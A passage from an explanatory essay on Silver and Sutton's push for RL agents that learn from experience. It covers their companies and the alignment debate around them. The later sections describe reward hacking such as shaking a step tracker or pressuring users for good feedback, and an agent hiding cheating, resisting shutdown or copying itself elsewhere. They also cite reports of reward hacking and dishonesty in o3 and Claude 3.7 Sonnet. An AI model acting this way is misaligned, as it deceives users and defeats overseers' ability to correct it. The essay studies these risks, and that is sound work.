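| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
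| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

On WebShop, the method needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat imitating the full set. The model's score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it wrote explanations for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, which supports Silver and Sutton's emphasis on consequences.

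The results give less support to the idea of doing without human data. Both methods treat the expert's action as the right one, so it is not obvious how a model trained with them could surpass the expert. Zhang and colleagues also applied RL afterward in three environments that provide a reward. Models that had learned from early experience outperformed those that had only imitated experts. Models that went straight from pretraining to RL did worst, and their training was unstable.

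*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes its training signal from users who fix the agent's mistakes. The agent is a Tencent Cloud tool that suggests code as a programmer types. When it makes a suggestion, the system records the code on either side of the cursor and waits for the programmer to move on. Another language model then trims the code that now fills the gap and filters out doubtful cases, and the result serves as the correct answer for training. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

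A tool can raise its acceptance rate by withholding low-confidence suggestions, and Dong and colleagues did train theirs to withhold some. But its share of all the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions cannot fully explain the improvement. The method is grounded in roughly the sense of the cake example, since programmers experience the consequences of the code they keep. But it also imitates programmers, who sometimes leave a quick hack in place. Dong and colleagues name two problems for future work that Silver's health agent would face from the start: determining which suggestions deserve credit when a task lasts for weeks, and learning where no answer is objectively correct.

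Grounded rewards also come in very different units, from heartbeats to tons of carbon dioxide, and a learning rule has to work with all of them. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested a rule that DiscoRL had produced. In a simple catching game, it still worked when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. But it was no better than two much older algorithms at finding rare rewards. In a test where the reward lies at the end of a long path, none of the three solved most of its runs beyond a depth of 12, and a goal such as better health takes more steps than that.

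### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was incorporated in London in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest ever seed round, led by Sequoia and Lightspeed. Its head of RL is Junhyuk Oh, one of the first researchers to use AI to discover RL algorithms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

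The method that Sequoia partners Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* is more radical than the essay, which still had a place for human data. Their article describes an agent with no pretraining and no human data, which learns everything from experience "in a world built to teach it". In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut. He says he will place agents inside simulations where they can learn to achieve goals and work together, but he would not give details.

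This is an odd change in the argument, because Silver and Sutton had offered grounded rewards as a way for RL to move from simulators to the real world. In a simulation, the designers decide what the agent can observe and what its actions lead to, so how grounded the reward is depends on them. Silver may have an answer, but he has not published one.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with Javed in 2026, after both left the AI company Keen Technologies. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The lab mainly aims to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew when it learns something new. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the solution is to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding new random units to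 try out. The lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes this is impossible with current hardware, but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

The two companies appear to differ on simulators. Sutton says that any simulation is "microscopic" next to the real world. When the interviewers brought up self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep fixing it. He wants agents to learn from "simulators they make themselves", meaning world models that they correct as they go. The companies also differ on human data. Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterward, while Ineffable rules it out.

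Javed's objection to simulators would be much weaker if Ineffable's agents could correct their simulations using real observations, but Silver has not said whether they will.

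## How Silver would keep such agents aligned, and the objections

Fry objected that an agent told to minimize resting heart rate could bring it to zero. Her objection was about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. She asked how Silver could be confident that the chosen metrics would not create new problems.

Silver's answer was human feedback, which he thinks has already worked well elsewhere in AI. In the part of his reply that Byrnes transcribes, he applied it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. If the system's overall goal were instead human well-being, and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness, Silver said, it would switch to a different combination of rewards as soon as its paperclips began to upset people. He thought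 such a system might even be "more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today". But he did not claim to have the answers, and he said getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

Silver's reply works best when harm builds slowly and the person can feel it. A user whose heart rate is falling too low will probably feel faint and complain long before it reaches zero. Feedback helps less against sudden harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine, or harm that nobody traces to the agent. Feedback also helps only if the agent lets people complain and lets their complaints change its reward.

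Three years earlier, Silver had seemed less concerned about which reward to choose. *DeepMind* (2022), a page of excerpts from the company's podcast, includes a February 2022 exchange about a doubt raised by Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, who found it hard to imagine one reward that could drive all of an agent's learning. Silver thought that "maybe we can put almost any reward into the system" and amazing things would happen, as long as the environment was complex enough. He said it would be fine for some future AIs to control satellites while others sailed boats or played chess. He called his view a hypothesis and did not guarantee that RL could reach general intelligence.

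The person who compiled the excerpts worried that Silver did not seem to be thinking about misaligned AI at all, and later welcomed the 2025 interview as progress. But Silver was answering Hadsell's doubt about how intelligence arises. A commenter on the page concluded from his answer that if almost any reward can produce great ability, a reward for making paperclips can too. The closer this hypothesis is to the truth, the more important it is to be able to steer the agent, and Silver has not dropped it, since the 2025 essay also cites it.

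### The risks and benefits in the essay

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks". An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, so it has to meet "a high bar of trust and responsibility". It may also be harder to interpret if it moves away from human data and human ways of thinking. This would partly result from the design, because Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of reasoning than human language. They also mention job losses and misuse.

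Silver and Sutton then offer three possible safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, while a fixed system may carry on as before. The agent could also detect that it is upsetting people and change its behavior. Second, people could correct a bad reward function by trial and error, through the bi-level scheme, much as they change the targets they set for each other when they see someone gaming them. Silver and Sutton add that, as with human targets, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Third, they suggest that the time needed for physical experiments, such as drug trials, may act as "a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement".

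Adaptation could also make an agent more dangerous. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that learns to "circumvent malfunctioning hardware". The same skill would help it get around an off switch that kept it from its reward. They do not explain how the agent would learn to treat an off switch differently from faulty hardware.

The need for physical experiments would slow drug development, but it is a poor safeguard against self-improvement, which could happen mostly in software. AlphaProof found its proofs, and DiscoRL its learning rules, without physical experiments. Silver's own company, Ineffable, has hired Junhyuk Oh, which Kahn takes as a sign that it will use automated RL research to move faster. Computing power would still limit the pace, and an agent can't learn how patients respond to a drug from a proof checker. The agent might therefore become much more intelligent while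 its knowledge of the physical world grew slowly.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AIs will be RL agents. But he thinks their plan would produce something like a human sociopath, an agent that cooperates with people only as long as that benefits it and then turns on them.

He begins with specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which the reward function encourages behavior its designer did not want. Van Roy (2025), in the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, compares this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Byrnes cites an RL example from the racing game *CoastRunners*, in which a boat scored points by spinning in circles, on fire, when its designers wanted it to follow the course. In the essay's fitness example, the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint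 shaker or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. A powerful enough agent could force the user to exercise without end. Adding human feedback to the reward does not solve the problem, because the agent can then get more reward by pressuring people into giving good feedback.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the reward function is right. An agent choosing between plans has not yet received the reward for any of them, so it relies on its value function, which estimates future reward from past experience. An inventive plan may be unlike anything in that experience. For example, Byrnes notes that many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics go further and, in effect, edit their own reward function by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is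 admirable in a person, but a programmer would find it hard to predict the aims of an agent that did the same. The reward that follows a plan normally corrects the value function for next time, but the correction would come too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself onto someone else's computer.

Developers already have a routine for both problems. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working and making money for quite a while. It fails once an agent is good enough at planning to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that expects to be switched off for cheating could hide the cheating or make itself hard to switch off. Warning signs might appear first, but he fears that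 developers would train those away too and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

This is the strongest part of the argument against Silver's paperclip answer, which also relies on changing the reward when people show distress. A capable agent would have reasons to interfere with that process. If it cares about reward as measured by its present reward function, it loses when people replace that function. If it cares about whatever reward is in force later, it gains by steering people toward one that is easy to satisfy.

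Silver might reply that an agent starts out too weak to pressure anyone successfully. Its first clumsy attempts would annoy the user and reduce its reward, so it would learn to avoid pressure and might keep that habit as it grew stronger. This is plausible, but the essay's agents never stop learning, so later experience could undo the habit once pressure began to increase their reward.

Byrnes also considers the bi-level scheme, but warns that the essay is vague and he may have misread it. He imagines a user with two buttons, "good" and "bad", and a small learning system that uses the button presses to set the weights on 100 signals. He calls the set of possible reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a better way of choosing among them cannot help if they all lead to dangerous behavior.

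### A third health plan

The invented health example shows how this might happen. After the user complained of anxiety, plan B, with its evening walks and earlier bedtime, won with a reward of 0.67. Suppose the agent now considers a plan C. Under this plan, it would keep the walks and the bedtime, but it would also press the user to report feeling calm and put the step tracker on a machine that shakes it.

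| Signal | Weight | Plan B | Plan C, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate improvement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sleep | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Steps | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Calm | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.67** | **0.81** |

Plan C wins, and changing the weights cannot make it lose. Its lead over plan B is always

0.6 × (weight on steps) + 0.2 × (weight on calm)

This is never below zero as long as the weights aren't negative. The best the system can do is set both weights to zero, which produces a tie and throws away the signal the user asked for. A separate satisfaction score would not reliably help either, since the agent could pressure the user about that too.

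The system could add a new signal, for example by comparing the step count with the location of the user's phone. That would reveal that the tracker was being shaken, and it might be enough for a simple health app. Byrnes expects a more capable agent to find a way around each new check. He invites readers to write down a reward function and promises to explain how an agent could game it. This is a good challenge, but it doesn't prove that every reward function fails, and Byrnes thinks a safe one probably exists.

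### Would an agent that cheats be useful?

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Sutton has also questioned in public talks whether people should worry at all. Byrnes quotes one talk in which Sutton said of supposedly threatening AIs that "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes objects that the essay itself makes many predictions about AIs that don't exist by reasoning about their algorithms, and that people can reason about the dangers in the same way. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference that September that certain organizations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, a claim about motives that, even if true, does not answer the technical argument.

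Sutton may also want something different from what Silver described to Fry, which depends on people continuing to correct the agent. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

One commenter on Byrnes's article suggested that developers would have to solve much of the reward hacking problem just to make agents highly capable. Suppose a company sets a million AI agents to work on AI research, and they learn to write papers that look good but are wrong. Progress would stall until the company fixed their rewards. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it is easy to build a game that an agent cannot cheat at. If the commenter is right, the tools that make agents useful would also help to align them.

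Byrnes replied that a simple reward button would be enough to make agents useful. The user would press it only when sure that the job had been done. An agent asked to earn a billion dollars would be rewarded only for money still in the bank after a waiting period, not for an impressive business plan. The user would not need to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn well from rare rewards, but Byrnes thinks any powerful agent will need that ability anyway. The arrangement would stop working once the agent could seize the button.

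This button is very close to what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward from a human, such as the report from the person who ate the cake. Both sides therefore expect that judging results after the fact can produce very useful agents, but they disagree about whether this method stays safe once an agent can control the judge.

Byrnes does not think the button could produce reliable alignment research, because people can believe wrong arguments about alignment for years. The commenter was more hopeful, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Another commenter thought the outcome would depend on when the fixes stop working. If they fail early, companies will have to invest in better ones, and if they last long enough, AI could help solve alignment. The dangerous case is if the fixes fail after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate alignment research.

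### MONA and the cost of shorter horizons

In 2025, other DeepMind researchers tried to limit the problem with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which changes how far ahead an agent's rewards extend.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns points if the program passes. Ordinary RL gives the first step some of the credit for those points, so the agent can learn to write tests that any program would pass. MONA credits each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent therefore gains nothing by writing worthless tests unless the overseer approves of them. MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0 and relies on the overseer to consider the future.

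In the health example, an agent trained with MONA would not learn to pressure the user in March to get better reports in April. But shaking the tracker earns reward immediately, so MONA would prevent that trick only if the overseer caught it.

MONA makes agents safer but less capable, because the overseer's approval is the kind of human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace, and it too can miss strategies that work better than they look. Byrnes notices that both groups at DeepMind use strikingly similar language to describe agents finding effective strategies that humans don't understand. Silver and Sutton hope for this, while the MONA researchers want to prevent it. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that truly general AI probably needs long-term goals, though he regrets it.

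### Agents without human habits

Language models trained with RL game their rewards. The commenter who linked reward hacking to usefulness cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that even a little RL can make the problem widespread. Byrnes also saw "small-but-increasing amounts of sociopathic behavior" as RL contributed more to models' abilities. But he expected the companies to fix o3's dishonesty soon by ordinary means, because obvious lying is about as easy to penalize as a wrong math answer.

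Byrnes worries about agents that pursue the wrong goal skillfully, but not all reward hacking is dangerous. If developers train a language model too hard against a network that predicts human ratings, he says, the model may print "bean" over and over because the network happens to score it highly.

We don't know how well the record of language models predicts the behavior of agents that have never seen human text. The boat in *CoastRunners* suggests that they will also exploit a faulty reward. Manipulating a user would be harder for them, because it requires understanding people, which language models learn from their training text and these agents would have to learn from experience.

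Human text may also make language models safer. Byrnes treats a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it is benign, because chatbots inherit their habits from people, most of whom have social drives such as empathy. An agent trained only by RL would not inherit these habits. Learning what people feel would not be enough to make it care about them, since a hunter can understand an animal well and still kill it. Byrnes thinks researchers might be able to copy whatever in the human brain makes kindness rewarding, but nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works.

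This is a bigger problem for Ineffable's agent than for the essay's agents. The essay's agents could start as language models and keep some human habits, although further RL might wear those habits away. Ineffable's agent, trained without human data, would start with none. Training it in a simulation would let its developers watch it misbehave without putting anyone at risk. But an agent that behaved well in the simulation might still misbehave outside it, where it might have more to gain from deceiving people.

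Silver has backed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Byrnes complains that the essay does not reflect this. Two of Ineffable's backers have since published announcements about the company. Huang and Lin wrote Sequoia's, and the other came from Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that is also giving Ineffable access to public supercomputers. Both announcements describe the discoveries the backers hope for but do not discuss how to keep the agent aligned. In 2025 Byrnes asked Silver to publish any alignment plan he thought might work, with the reward function in pseudocode, so that other researchers could look for ways to game it.
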